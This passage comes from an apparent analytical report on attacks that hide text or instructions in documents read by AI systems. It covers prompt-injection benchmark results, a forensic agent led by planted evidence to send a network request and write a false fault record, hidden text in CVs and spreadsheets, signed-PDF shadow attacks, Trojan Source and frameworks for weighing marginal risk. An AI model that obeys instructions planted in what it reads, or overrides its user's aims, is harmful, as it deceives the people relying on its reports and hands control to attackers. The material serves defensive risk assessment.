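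The 56.9% isn't really a result for Fable 5.1 either, because a safety filter for dangerous hacking requests sent roughly 64% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was on that model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. It might have resisted the rerouted requests less well, since the filter may have diverted the most potent ones. Someone who had chosen Fable 5.1 would still have had an agent that followed a stranger's instructions.

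Ranking vendors by such tests is also risky. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on another model that Gray Swan attacked with Shade, cautions that Shade was trained against Claude models. On the shared benchmark, OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on, while Anthropic tested without its protections against planted instructions.

Results for agents in physical settings are far worse than the vendors' own results. The instructions were in emails, vendor updates and device driver output, and some agents followed them even when they conflicted with the scene in front of the agent. No model refused or asked for confirmation. The percentages match nine and ten successes out of 11, so the test was probably small. An agent might have good reason to act on a vendor update, which makes a false one harder to reject than an order to send files to a stranger.

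More reasoning didn't help in that study. The rate of unsafe outcomes for GPT-6 Astra rose from 72% at the lowest reasoning effort to 94% at the highest, across all tests, including some in which the user asked for something harmful. Newer or more capable models weren't consistently safer in *INFUSE* either. Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time on GPT-5, 12.6% on the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4% on the small GPT-5-Nano, though a small model may fail to carry out some of the instructions it tries to follow.

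Still, leading models have improved quickly on the vendors' tests. VentureBeat reported February 2026 figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 as it operated a computer through the screen. Without safeguards, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th. In September, 200 attempts per scenario against Fable 5.1 succeeded at least once in only 2 of 14 scenarios (14%). Fable 5.1 has also been superseded, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its replacement in November.

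Older results for defences need more caution. Breitinger and colleagues cite a 2024 method that marked untrusted text and cut the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2%. Its inventors warned that an attacker who learned the marking scheme could imitate it. The low rate applies to the attacks of 2024, and attackers have had time to study the method since then.

### Forged orders and fraud

People also follow instructions in documents. In a common fraud, an employee receives an email that appears to come from a director and transfers money as instructed. Lang (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that OpenAI has come to see planted instructions as similar to social engineering, the manipulation of employees. On this view, a model is like a gullible employee, and companies already know how to guard against employees being deceived.

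But fraud usually works on a person through a false claim. The employee pays because they believe the director sent the email, and would not pay if they knew who wrote it. Even the restaurant managers who strip-searched their staff believed they were talking to a police officer. Attackers often disguise planted instructions too, as notices from an official system, but a model may comply even when it suspects the truth, as the forensic agent did when it contacted the web address. Teaching a model to recognise fraud may therefore help less than teaching a person to.

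An employee also sees the message, so they can show it to a colleague, telephone the director or hand it to the police afterwards. If the instruction is in white text, the person whose authority the model is using doesn't see it and can't do any of these things. Hiding the instruction makes the attack harder to catch, but it doesn't explain why the model obeys. Breitinger and colleagues used notes that anyone could read, and point out that hiding a note from the examiner doesn't make a model less likely to follow it.

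A person who pays a forged invoice may have to answer for it, which gives them a reason to pause over an odd request. A model can't lose its job or face a court. The blame falls on the user, the employer or the vendor, and the user may never have seen the text that caused the harm. Companies that let staff approve payments rely partly on this accountability, and they lose it when they give the same authority to an agent.

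The largest difference may be scale. Anthropic points out that an attacker doesn't need to pick a victim, because the same email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it. Fraudsters send bulk email too, but the people who read it differ in experience and mood, and one who becomes suspicious can warn the rest. Copies of an AI product, by contrast, share the same model and often the same standing instructions.

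An attacker can therefore test an attack in advance. According to Breitinger and colleagues, a commercial forensic product gives all its customers the same prompts and workflows, so a suspect can study the product at home and plant only text that works. The suspect has to guess the right product and version, or find text that works on several. Gray Swan's benchmark contains such text, because the company chose attacks that had succeeded against more than one model.

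Uniformity can also help the defender. A vendor that finds a weakness can update every copy of the product, whereas fraud training always misses some employees and is forgotten by others.

### Evidence that gives orders

Criminal investigators have long expected suspects to interfere with evidence. *Anti-forensics* is any attempt to make evidence unavailable or less useful. One classification from 2006 lists four methods: destroying evidence, hiding it, eliminating it and counterfeiting it. Other classifications add attacks on the investigator's tools. An October 2026 review by Breitinger and colleagues found that this literature covers attacks on the data, the tools and the examiner's judgement, but not attacks on a reader that treats evidence as instructions.

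Practical guidance had the same omission. SOLVE-IT, a shared catalogue of forensic techniques and their weaknesses, already had an entry for questioning case data through an AI system, but none of the 34 weaknesses it listed involved evidence a suspect had prepared to manipulate the model.

Breitinger and colleagues propose a new classification with five techniques. It follows a piece of evidence through an investigation and asks what the suspect can do at each step:

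- **Destruction:** the evidence is gone before anyone examines it.
- **Hiding:** the evidence is there, but the reader doesn't find it.
- **Obstruction:** the reader finds the evidence but can't process all of it, for example because it exceeds the model's context window.
- **Modification:** the reader processes the evidence and draws a wrong conclusion from its content.
- **Injection:** the evidence takes control of the reader.

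The paper attributes only injection to the arrival of generative models, and treats even that as an extension of older attacks that exploited flaws in forensic software. A vendor can fix such a flaw, but a planted instruction relies on the same ability to follow instructions that makes a model useful to investigators.

One attack can fall under two of these headings. If a suspect uses white text to hide an instruction to ignore a file, the attack is injection because the model reads the instruction, and hiding because the examiner doesn't see it. An examiner who finds the text has dealt only with the hiding, unless they also check what the model did with the instruction.

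Injection can also make the investigators' own software carry out a suspect's planted instructions after the police have seized the device. This goes beyond traditional anti-forensics, which aims to change what investigators find.

Breitinger and colleagues showed that planted text changed the conclusion a model reported, put a false record of a fault on the examiner's computer, and caused that computer to send a network request that could have alerted the suspect. Each result came from a single run with a small model. In wider testing, larger models followed the planted text less often, and many attempts failed because the model never opened the planted note.

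### What the model is allowed to do

Changing the conclusion required only that the model could read the evidence. The false record and the network request also required extra tools for writing files and fetching web pages, which the examiner had given the model. David C suggests assuming, as a worst case, that a successful attacker can do whatever they could have done with direct access to the model's tools. If the model can read a mailbox and make payments, that would include reading the mail and sending money.

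People often add such tools for ordinary reasons. The 18 functions connecting the model to the forensic software were all read-only, so an examiner who wanted the model to save its notes had to add a tool that could write files. The program that ran the model asked for approval before each use of a tool, but it also let the examiner allow everything with one click. Breitinger and colleagues consider this a weak safeguard, since an examiner who faces many requests may well choose to allow everything.

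Limiting a model to reading files protects the computer, but the model may still wrongly report that a disk contains nothing of interest. If the examiner believes the report, the investigation may end there, which could matter more than a stray file on a workstation. The original disk would be intact, with a hash to prove it, because the mistake is in the report.

Similarly, the model that scores CVs in the recruitment system may have no tools, but its score can decide who gets an interview. The severity of an attack therefore depends on how people use the model's answer as well as on what the model can do by itself. People tend to check automated results less carefully than their own work (*automation bias*). Breitinger and colleagues argue that, because of this bias, an attacker only needs to get the model to produce an answer that the examiner will accept without looking closely. They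 counted an attack as successful even when the model added a caveat, unless the caveat was specific enough to lead the examiner to the error.

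## What tampering controls do and do not check

Organisations that handle important documents already protect them against tampering by hashing and signing files, restricting who can edit them, recording who has held them, reviewing them before approval and scanning them for malware. None of these controls checks whether a person and a machine get the same content from a file.

### The question each control settles

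A *hash* is a short string that software calculates from all the bytes in a file. Changing a single byte almost certainly produces a different hash. If a company records the hash of an approved contract, anyone can recalculate it later to check whether the file has changed.

The hash covers the file but not what a program extracts from it. Two extractors can return different totals from the same budget spreadsheet, with the same hash. A vendor can also change the machine view by updating its extractor, and every recorded hash will still match. Li points out that comparing the extracted total with the value stored in the cell also finds no discrepancy, because the extractor returned exactly what the file stored.

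A *digital signature* adds an identity to the hash. Anyone with the signer's public key can confirm that the holder of the matching secret key signed those bytes, but the signature doesn't record what was on the signer's screen.

Access control limits who can open or edit a file, and version control keeps each version along with the account that saved it. Together they show where the current version came from. If a supplier follows the normal upload process with an invoice that contains hidden text, the version history will look normal.

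A custody record lists everyone who has held an item since collection. It helps a court decide whether anyone had the opportunity to alter the evidence, but it can't cover what happened before collection.

Human review is the only one of these controls that considers what the document means. The reviewer decides whether the content is acceptable, but normally looks only at what is displayed. Few reviewers have time to click on every cell and open the speaker notes in every file.

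Malware scanners look for harmful code. Li argues that they miss extraction attacks because the files are valid and contain no such code. The files use standard features of Word, Excel and PowerPoint in ways the specification allows.

### Three positions for an attacker

How much these controls help depends on the attacker's position.

An attacker may alter a file after someone has approved it. For example, an employee might replace an approved contract with a copy that contains hidden text. Tampering controls mostly work well against this, and a hash is more reliable than a reviewer because it detects changes that aren't visible on the page. But someone has to check the hash, and if they respond to a mismatch by asking a manager to look at the page again, the manager may well approve the altered copy.

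An attacker may instead submit a file for approval. The planted content is there from the start, so the organisation hashes, signs and stores it with the rest of the file. Only the reviewer could stop it, and a reviewer who looks at the page will miss anything the page doesn't show. Attackers have many opportunities to do this. Liu and Ming list invoices, contracts, compliance submissions and manuscripts among the outside documents that companies feed to AI systems. Li adds templates from public websites, which people download, look over and reuse.

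The attacker may be the document's legitimate author. Applicants write their own CVs, litigants write their own court filings, and suspects decide what to keep on their own laptops. Nobody has tampered with these files, because their authors were entitled to choose their contents.

| Control | Question it settles | Attacker alters an approved file | Attacker submits a file for approval | Attacker is the legitimate author |
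|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Are the bytes the same as before? | Reveals the change | Matches, with the planted content included | Matches, with the planted content included |
| Digital signature | Did the holder of this key sign these bytes? | Usually reveals the change | Covers the planted content if someone signs the file | Confirms who the author is |
| Access and version control | Who could edit the file, and who saved each version? | Blocks or records the change | Records an ordinary submission | Records an ordinary submission, if the file is in the system at all |
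| Custody record | Who has held the item since collection? | Narrows down who could have done it | Starts too late | Starts too late |
| Human review | Is the displayed content acceptable? | Helps only if someone reviews the file again and the change is visible | Misses what the page doesn't show | Misses what the page doesn't show, and may not happen before the machine reads the file |
| Malware scan | Does the file contain harmful code? | Finds nothing wrong with planted text | Finds nothing wrong with planted text | Finds nothing wrong with planted text |

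The controls still have some value against a legitimate author, but only if someone finds the planted text. A signature or a version history then ties the text to whoever submitted it, which makes the attack harder to deny and may deter some people.

### Seized evidence

An attack on digital evidence can succeed even when every control works correctly. In the process Breitinger and colleagues describe, investigators hash and preserve the original evidence before a model is involved, and the model reads a working copy.

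Suppose a suspect saves a misleading note on a laptop in March and the police seize the laptop in June. The police copy the disk, including the note, and record its hash. The custody record correctly lists everyone who handles the laptop from then on. If anyone changed the note after the seizure, the hash would no longer match. The procedure therefore guarantees that the model receives the note exactly as the suspect wrote it.

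The suspect needs no access to the investigation, because until the seizure they control the files' content, structure, metadata and encoding. Altering the evidence afterwards is much harder, because the suspect would have to get past the police and their records.

Breitinger and colleagues loaded their simulated disks into Autopsy, a forensic program, with its data integrity module switched on. All three of their attacks still worked, because none of them altered the evidence.

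A hash could have helped against one of the attacks, the false record of a faulty disk. An examiner could have recalculated the hash and shown that the copy hadn't changed since the police made it, which would have been a reason to doubt the record. But a hash wouldn't help against a false claim about what a photograph shows.

Hashes never protected investigators from misleading evidence. A suspect could always support a false alibi by leaving a genuine receipt for the police to find, and the police would carefully preserve it. Investigators relied on an examiner to compare the receipt with other evidence and recognize the deception.

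Breitinger and colleagues identify two cases in which that safeguard fails. The model may read more evidence than the examiner can, and it may never receive evidence that the examiner could have used to correct it, as with the rhinoceros photographs.

A model can also catch things that an examiner would miss. Examiners don't normally compare a photograph's location data with the scene it shows, so routine review is unlikely to reveal a conflict between them. A model that receives both can compare them, and Breitinger and colleagues consider it the only reader able to detect the conflict. The deception succeeds if the model resolves the conflict without reporting it.

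Because the planted text is preserved, another examiner who doubts the model's report can return to the original disk, find the note and show that it was there before the seizure. Tracing an error this way is harder if the laboratory's models share memory across cases, because text planted on one disk could influence unrelated investigations whose own evidence is intact and correctly hashed.

### What you see is what you sign

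Specialists in digital signatures worried about differences between a file's contents and its appearance long before people gave documents to language models. Their principle of "what you see is what you sign" holds that a signature should apply to the content the signer saw. This matters most when the signature is legally binding.

In 2005, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues called the principle "what you see is what you sign" "intrinsically wrong" as a description of what happens, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*. A person signs the bits of a file but sees only one of their possible representations. Extracted text is another representation of the same bits, so the point applies equally to machine readers.

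Researchers had already suggested letting people sign only simple formats, such as plain text, whose appearance can't change by itself, but this would have ruled out many useful documents. They had also suggested making signers use a trusted viewer, which would have had to handle every format that anyone might want to sign.

### Signed PDFs that show something else

Attacks on signed PDFs showed that the problem was practical. A PDF viewer should warn the user if someone has changed a signed document. But people often need to add comments or a second signature after the first person signs, so the PDF format lets software append changes to the end of the file. The first signature covers a fixed range of bytes, so it remains valid after these additions. The viewer has to determine whether they are harmless.

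In 2019, researchers found that almost all the PDF applications they tested could display altered content while reporting a valid signature. Most vendors fixed the problems promptly, according to the researchers' blog post *Shadow Attacks* (Web-in-Security, 2020). The researchers had recommended a warning whenever a file contained anything outside the signed range, but this would also have flagged legitimate second signatures, which the PDF standard allows. Vendors instead made their viewers classify changes made after signing as "potentially dangerous" or "harmless" (Ruhr University Bochum, 2020).

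In *Shadow Attacks*, Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann (2021) then looked for harmful uses of the changes that PDF viewers treated as harmless. The attacker prepares a document with extra content that the signer can't see. After the signer returns it, the attacker makes a small permitted change that reveals the extra content. In one demonstration, the signer saw a donation form with a charity's bank details, and the recipient saw the attacker's details above the same valid signature. Of the 29 viewers tested, 16 were vulnerable, including Adobe's and Foxit's.

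Security Affairs' *Shadow attacks allow replacing content in signed PDF files* reports that Adobe, Foxit and LibreOffice released fixes, but many other vendors did not respond to the researchers. Mainka and colleagues also built a tool that checks files for hidden content before signing and for signs of an attack afterwards. They concluded that vendors had to choose between following the PDF standard and being secure, because the attacks used only features that the standard permits.

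These attacks support the view that the problem is old, because the signer approved one thing and the recipient read another without the signature failing. But the attacker still has to change the file after the signer approves it, so a hash of the complete signed file would expose the change even though the signature doesn't. An attack on a machine reader needs no later change, because the page and the extracted text can differ even though both come from the same bytes.

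Both readers were also people. In one attack, the recipient saw a false account number on the page, but copying it produced the original number, so text extraction would have given the safer result. Liu and Ming treat signed PDFs as a separate problem because attacks on them target signature checking.

### PDF Mirage

*PDF Mirage* (2017) is a closer precedent because people read the page while software acted on the extracted text. Markwood and colleagues observed that people tend to trust PDFs because common software can't easily edit them. Their attack used altered fonts to exploit that trust without editing a finished document.

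To test the attack on reviewer assignment, the researchers rebuilt the system that INFOCOM, a computer networking conference, used. It compared the words in each submission with those in the reviewers' own publications. They supplied it with 2,094 papers by 114 members of a conference committee and tried the attack on another 100 papers. The text of the altered papers would have looked normal to a reviewer. In the test on the plagiarism checker Turnitin, they aimed for a similarity score of 5% to 15%, because even honest work shares some common phrases with other texts, so a score of zero would look suspicious.

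To test search engines, the researchers submitted five well-known papers whose extracted text was gibberish. The attack misled three search engines, which kept the files, but it failed on Google, which later removed them.

Markwood and colleagues also proposed a defence, which renders each distinct character that a document uses from each font and checks that its shape matches the letter the file declares. This typically means processing 100 to 2,000 characters, rather than the 50,000 to 75,000 on the pages of a paper. They found the method faster and more accurate than reading the whole document as an image. It detects characters that look like one letter and extract as another, but it wouldn't detect white text or a misleading reading order.

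The check did not become universal, since altered fonts still misled AI services in the tests by Liu and Ming nine years later.

### Trojan Source

Trojan Source is probably the strongest precedent, because it got past a kind of human review that many organisations rely on. Operating systems and other critical open-source projects accept code from volunteers and, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Trojan Source* (2021), depend on people to review all of it. Experienced developers noticed an earlier attempt to slip a vulnerability into the Unix kernel by changing a single symbol.

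In *Trojan Source*, Boucher and Anderson showed how an attacker could get past such reviewers. Unicode includes invisible characters that control the direction of text, so that a Hebrew phrase can appear correctly inside an English sentence. In program code, these characters can make the reviewer see the text in a different order from the one the compiler processes. In one example, a short program appears to subtract 50 from a bank balance of 100, but it stops before the subtraction and the balance stays at 100. The method worked in all 12 programming languages they tested.

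This attacker submits a file for approval. The version history correctly records who contributed the code, and the reviewer correctly judges what is on the screen. Once the reviewer accepts the code, the company may build it into a product and sign the product too.

Boucher and Anderson told 19 companies and organisations about the problem 99 days before publishing it, so that they could prepare. All 19 acknowledged the report. Some closed the issue at once because it did not match a type of attack they knew, but nine eventually committed to a fix.

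GitHub, Bitbucket, GitLab and the code editor Visual Studio Code made the reviewer's view more accurate by starting to show the invisible characters. GitHub also added a warning banner.

The Rust Security Response WG's *Security advisory for rustc (CVE-2021-42574)* (2021) announced that the Rust compiler would reject the characters by default. The GCC compiler began to warn about them. The Clang project put a check in a separate tool, partly to keep its compiler fast. The Java team left the language unchanged because it considered this a problem for code editors.

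Boucher and Anderson favour fixing compilers, since a single change to a compiler protects everyone who uses it, whatever editor the reviewer has. They also note that the language specifications had not changed, so a new compiler could have the same weakness.

The attack seems to have been rare or unknown before publication. GitHub searched more than a billion code changes from 2021 and found 7,444 suspicious ones, of which 98.8% were false alarms. The rest used similar techniques, but the paper's examples include a security tool's demonstration and experiments by two recipients of the confidential warning. The Rust team searched every package ever published in its main repository and found five that contained the characters, all for harmless reasons.

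Those searches also show why a strict rule was practical. Programmers seldom need the invisible characters in code, and those who do can write them in a visible form. Office files often contain speaker notes and other hidden content, so such a simple rule would not work for them.

Researchers soon tried related tricks on AI systems. Boucher, Pajola and colleagues (2023) tested deceptive text encodings on ordinary search engines and then on Bing's GPT-4 search, Google's Bard and models that summarise text.

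### The approving reader and the acting reader

The *approving reader* checks a document, and the *acting reader* is the one whose reading of it leads to a decision or an action. In Trojan Source, these are the programmer and the compiler. For a signed PDF, they are the signer and the recipient.

The budget spreadsheet shows why Li expects the most risk when one person checks a file and another acts on the model's output. Suppose a manager opens the file in Excel, sees $1,000 and approves it. A colleague in finance then asks an AI system how much to release, and it answers 1,000,000. Neither person sees both figures, and the colleague has reason to trust the 1,000,000 because the manager approved the file.

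Many companies have one employee approve payments and another make them, so that a dishonest employee can't do both. This arrangement assumes that both employees read the same thing, which is true if they both open the spreadsheet in Excel. If the second employee relies on a machine reader, the separation that protects the company against staff fraud also means that neither employee sees both the Excel view and the machine reader's output.

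Many readers can act on a document that was approved only once. If a company adds the approved spreadsheet to a collection that its AI system searches, the inflated total can appear in answers to people who have never heard of the file. This may happen months later, when the manager no longer remembers the amount.

Sometimes no one reads and approves the document. In hiring, which Li gives as an example of the separation, software may screen a CV before any recruiter opens it.

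The separation also matters when one person has both roles. If someone uploads a 200-page contract because they have no time to read it, they have approved little more than the first page.

The records can also mislead anyone who investigates afterwards. In the budget example, the approval log shows that the manager approved a file with the same hash as the file the AI system read. An investigator who extracts the stored value will find 1,000,000 and may conclude that the manager approved a million dollars. To find out what the manager saw, the investigator has to open the file in Excel.

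## How to argue whether the risk is new

Someone who wants a company to overpay can prepare a budget spreadsheet that misleads its AI system, or forge an invoice that misleads its accountant. If the accountant would have paid the forged invoice, the company loses the money either way. The harm is a *relocated risk*, meaning it would have occurred by another route and now occurs through the machine reader. If the accountant would have caught the forgery, the company is worse off with the AI system. The difference is the system's *marginal risk*, which is the risk with the system minus the risk in a stated baseline without it.

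### Three claims

People who call the risk new may mean any of three things:

- **New path:** the machine reader creates a way to cause harm that didn't exist before.
- **More harm:** total harm is higher with the machine reader than without it.
- **Missed by controls:** the organisation's existing controls neither prevent nor reveal the attack.

Any one of these can be true while the other two are false.

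| Example | New path? | More harm? | Missed by controls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee swaps an approved contract for a copy with hidden text, and a routine hash check exposes the swap before anyone uses the copy | Yes | No | No |
| A company stops telephoning suppliers to confirm invoices once an AI system handles them, and pays more ordinary forgeries | No | Yes | No, because the telephone call would still work |
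| A suspect leaves a genuine receipt for the police to find in support of a false alibi, and they hash and preserve it | No | No | Yes, by hashes and custody records |

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) defines marginal risk as new threats that AI either introduces or amplifies. This definition combines two claims, because an introduced threat is a new path of attack, while an amplified one may be an old path that now does more harm.

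The reader swap replaces the machine with a person and leaves the file unchanged. It can show only that an attack path is new, because an attacker who expected a person to read the file would probably have prepared a different one.

### The relocation argument

According to the relocation argument, a machine reader adds little risk and needs few new controls. The argument has three premises.

1. **The attackers would have tried anyway.** Applicants who hide text in their CVs, for example, would otherwise have invented a qualification. An assessor could look for evidence by comparing how often applicants lied before and after an employer started using AI. But hidden text may attract people who would never forge a certificate, because it takes little effort and may feel more like gaming a machine than lying to a person.
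2. **They would have succeeded about as often and done as much harm.** To support this, an assessor needs a success rate for the old method against people who do the job under normal time pressure. The premise is weakest for attacks that have no equivalent against a person. The visible note that made a forensic agent contact a web address would probably not have persuaded an examiner to do the same.
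3. **Existing controls cover the new method too.** An organisation can test this by putting planted text in sample files and running them through its usual checks. Controls on the outcome may do well, since a call to the supplier works whoever or whatever read the invoice. Controls on the file, such as hashes and signatures, do badly when the attacker wrote it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, applies a standard much like the second premise to advanced AI models. It considers a model to increase marginal risk only if the model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". By that standard, hidden text in a CV adds little risk if it works no better than listing an invented job.

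The argument can also be partly right. If half the attackers would have tried another method anyway and succeeded as often, about half the harm is relocated rather than new. If all of them would have, but the organisation's existing controls don't work against the new attack, total harm stays the same and the organisation loses its means of reducing it. For example, an employer's skill at checking references doesn't help against hidden text.

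### The new-risk argument

The opposing argument concludes that machine readers add risk and that organisations need new controls. It has four premises.

1. **Some content affects a machine reader but not a person doing the same job.** Reader-swap tests can establish this, and for planted claims the evidence is already strong. For planted instructions, a sceptic can reply that vendors are closing the gap, at least in their own tests.
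2. **Attackers get such content to machine readers whose answers matter.** Laboratory tests can't show this. Guo and colleagues grade the evidence for AI-assisted cyberattacks on a four-step scale that would also suit document attacks: no demonstrated effect, research papers only, early cases in the real world, and large-scale use. A sceptic can point out how few attacks Nakibly and Babo found in hidden text on GitHub. Rare attacks can still be serious, but then the argument has to rest on how much damage each one does.
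3. **Much of the resulting harm would not have happened otherwise.** The evidence has to show what the same attackers would have done if they had expected a human reader. Nobody can observe that directly, so any figure will rest partly on judgement.
4. **Existing controls leave too much of the harm in place.** The test with sample files applies here too. Even if the controls fail it, a small change may be enough to fix them, such as showing reviewers the extracted text, much as some code editors began showing invisible characters after Trojan Source. A risk can be new and also short-lived.

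To measure how much harm would not have happened if people had read the applications instead of an AI system, an employer could post two similar job advertisements and state truthfully in one that only people will read the applications. Applicants need to know this because they write for the reader they expect. Randomly assigning applications to people or the AI system would only repeat the reader swap on a larger scale, since the human screeners would receive hidden text in place of the lies that some applicants would have told if they had expected a human reader.

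Both sides can accept that some content affects only machines. They disagree about what attackers would otherwise have done and how well existing controls can adapt, so another demonstration that a model repeats hidden text will do little to settle the argument.

### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing marginal risk. The framework is designed for *open foundation models*, general-purpose AI models whose weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) are widely available. The concern there is that a criminal will use the model against someone else. In a document attack, the victim is the one using the model, so the comparison must be with a world without the machine reader rather than one without open models.

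| Step | For open models | Adapted to document attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Name the misuse, how it would happen, and who would do it with what resources | Name who prepares the file, who approves it, which machine reader acts on it and what harm follows |
| 2. Existing risk | Describe how much of this misuse occurs without open models | Estimate how often people cause the same harm by deceiving human readers or older software |
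| 3. Existing defences | List technical and legal defences, such as spam filters and criminal law | List the controls that stop the old method, such as reference checks, calls to suppliers and second approvals |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | Show what open models add, given the existing risk and defences | Show how much harm occurs with the machine reader beyond what would have occurred without it |
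| 5. Ease of defending against the new risk | Consider how defences could change, including with the help of AI | Consider whether better extraction, a fuller view for reviewers or tighter limits on agents would close the gap, and at what cost |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | State assumptions about technology, attackers and defences | State what is guesswork, especially what attackers would otherwise have done |

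For the budget spreadsheet, the attacker has to be someone whose files the company accepts, and the harm is an overpayment. People already inflate budgets and forge invoices, so some of the risk already exists. The company's current defences include the manager's approval and perhaps a payment system that won't release more than the manager approved. If the manager typed $1,000 into that system, it would block a larger payment whatever the AI system reported.

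The evidence of marginal risk is uneven. Li's tests show that the number format usually misleads AI products, but they don't show how often anyone would try it on a real company. The defence looks easy, since at least one extractor already returns the displayed value. The main assumption is that the finance team relies on the AI system's answer without opening the file. On these facts, the attack poses little risk to a company with a strict payment system and much more to one that pays whatever its AI system reports.

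Kapoor and colleagues used their framework to examine seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They point out that these studies don't, by themselves, show that open models increase the risk to society, though that doesn't make the studies wrong.

In their own preliminary assessments, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers have long had tools for this and defenders can use AI as well. They judged it considerable for altered sexual images made without consent. Photo-editing software could already produce such images, but open models increased the harm by making it much easier for people without the skills.

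Telephoning a supplier works for the same reason as an email filter, which Kapoor and colleagues give as an example of a defence that carries over to attacks involving AI. The filter can catch a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it. Neither control depends on the part of the attack that AI changed.

As its authors acknowledge, the framework gives no way to weigh a technology's benefits against its risks, and it covers only threats that someone has already thought of. The second limit matters here because document attacks are so varied that a company can assess white text, find the risk low, and learn nothing about number formats.

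### Risk with the AI minus risk without it

*MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) defines marginal risk as the risk of the new system minus the risk of the baseline. The result is positive if the new system adds risk and negative if it reduces risk.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, apply the formula to government tenders, in which suppliers bid for public contracts. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Two people normally score each bid independently. In the pilot system an AI model, GPT-4o, replaced one of them:

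Marginal risk = R(AI + human) − R(human + human)

R covers several kinds of risk, including reliability, security, fairness, privacy and cost, so a system can improve on one and get worse on another. Chen and colleagues count one system as better overall only if it is no worse on any chosen measure and better on at least one. Otherwise they call the two systems incomparable.

Nobody knew the correct score for each bid, so Lee and colleagues measured how inconsistent the two reviewers' judgements were. On 200 synthetic tenders, the inconsistency rate was 3.0% for two people and 2.8% for a person paired with the AI model, a marginal risk of −0.2 percentage points. The difference is less than half a case in 200, so it supports the claim that the new process is no less consistent but is little evidence that it is better.

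Lee and colleagues conclude that the organisation can safely adopt AI-based review. That conclusion goes too far for bids written to manipulate the model, which bidders have an obvious motive to submit. They list security as a risk, but the case study does not describe a test with hostile documents.

Consistency is also a poor measure of resistance to attack, because the models that Güler and colleagues misled gave the same wrong diagnosis almost every time.

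Keeping one human reviewer may still provide some protection. Chen and colleagues describe a similar procedure in which a third person steps in if the two scores differ by more than a set amount, such as one point on a five-point scale. If the human reviewer works independently, a planted instruction that sharply raises the model's score will trigger this check. A small increase, like the average one Wanjura and colleagues found for leading models, would not trigger it but could still decide a close contest.

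### A worked example

Suppose an employer uses an AI system to screen 10,000 job applications. Every figure in this example is an assumption chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

- 100 of the applications contain hidden text.
- The hidden text reaches the model in 80% of those, or 80 applications.
- It changes the outcome in 10% of those 80, which gives 8 wrong decisions.

Now suppose only people screened the applications. Some of the same 100 applicants would have lied on the visible page instead, causing *b* wrong decisions. The marginal harm is 8 − *b*.

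| Wrong decisions without the AI system (*b*) | Marginal harm (8 − *b*) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | All the harm is new |
| 5 | 3 | Five of the wrong decisions are relocated and three are new |
| 8 | 0 | Pure relocation |

Someone who studied only the AI system would count 8 wrong decisions in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, they would also need evidence about human screeners and the applicants who would have lied to them. If *b* were above 8, the result would be negative, because those applicants would have done more damage by lying to people than by attacking the AI system.

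The subtraction assumes that applicants use hidden text instead of lying, but some may do both. Suppose all of them tell the same lies as before, and those lies still cause 5 wrong decisions in addition to the 8 from hidden text. The total with the AI system is then 13, so the marginal harm is 8 even though *b* is 5. An assessor should therefore check whether the visible parts of these applications are honest.

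How the assessor reports the result also matters, because a percentage can make a small increase sound alarming. With *b* at 5, wrong decisions by these applicants rise by 60%, which is 3 more decisions in 10,000 applications. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends absolute figures for this reason, noting that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

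A single figure can also look more precise than it is. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) asks experts for the lowest and highest plausible values as well as a best guess. If the share of outcomes that hidden text changes could be anywhere from 2% to 30%, the 8 wrong decisions become a range from 1.6 to 24. With *b* at 5, the marginal harm could be between −3.4 and 19, so the assessor couldn't be sure that the AI system had made things worse. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises leaving a margin of safety for such uncertainty when setting limits on severe AI risks.

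### Choosing the baseline

Critics of marginal risk can object that an assessor may get almost any answer by choosing a convenient baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several baselines that AI companies use: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. An employer could similarly compare its AI system with human screeners, the keyword-matching software it used before, last year's AI system, or the product other employers use.

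If the old software made 10 wrong decisions because of hidden keywords, an AI system that makes 8 is an improvement. The same system could still be worse than careful human screeners, so the employer has to say whether it is comparing the system with the old software or with people.

The most useful baseline is usually what the organisation would do without the machine reader. If nobody would otherwise read a 200-page contract, comparing the AI system with a careful lawyer makes the system look worse than it should. Comparing the system with no reading makes it look better than it should if the organisation could easily have sent the contract to a lawyer.

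Reliable figures on how well human readers perform are hard to find. Chen and colleagues observe that organisations usually accept an existing process because it hasn't caused a major failure or because they have nothing better, and that they rarely measure its risks. The correct answer may emerge only years later or be too expensive to establish, and some organisations resist tracking how well their reviewers perform. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies related to safety cases and found that claims of being no worse than a baseline often left unclear how safe the baseline was. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue that human baselines in AI evaluations need more rigour and transparency.

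Where no records exist, experienced staff can estimate *b*, though someone should check their judgement. Murray and colleagues tested one cybersecurity expert's judgement by asking for a review of 12 probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified. The expert objected to all three. That is encouraging, but it was one person in a field with plenty of historical data, whereas few recruiters learn which applicants successfully lied to them.

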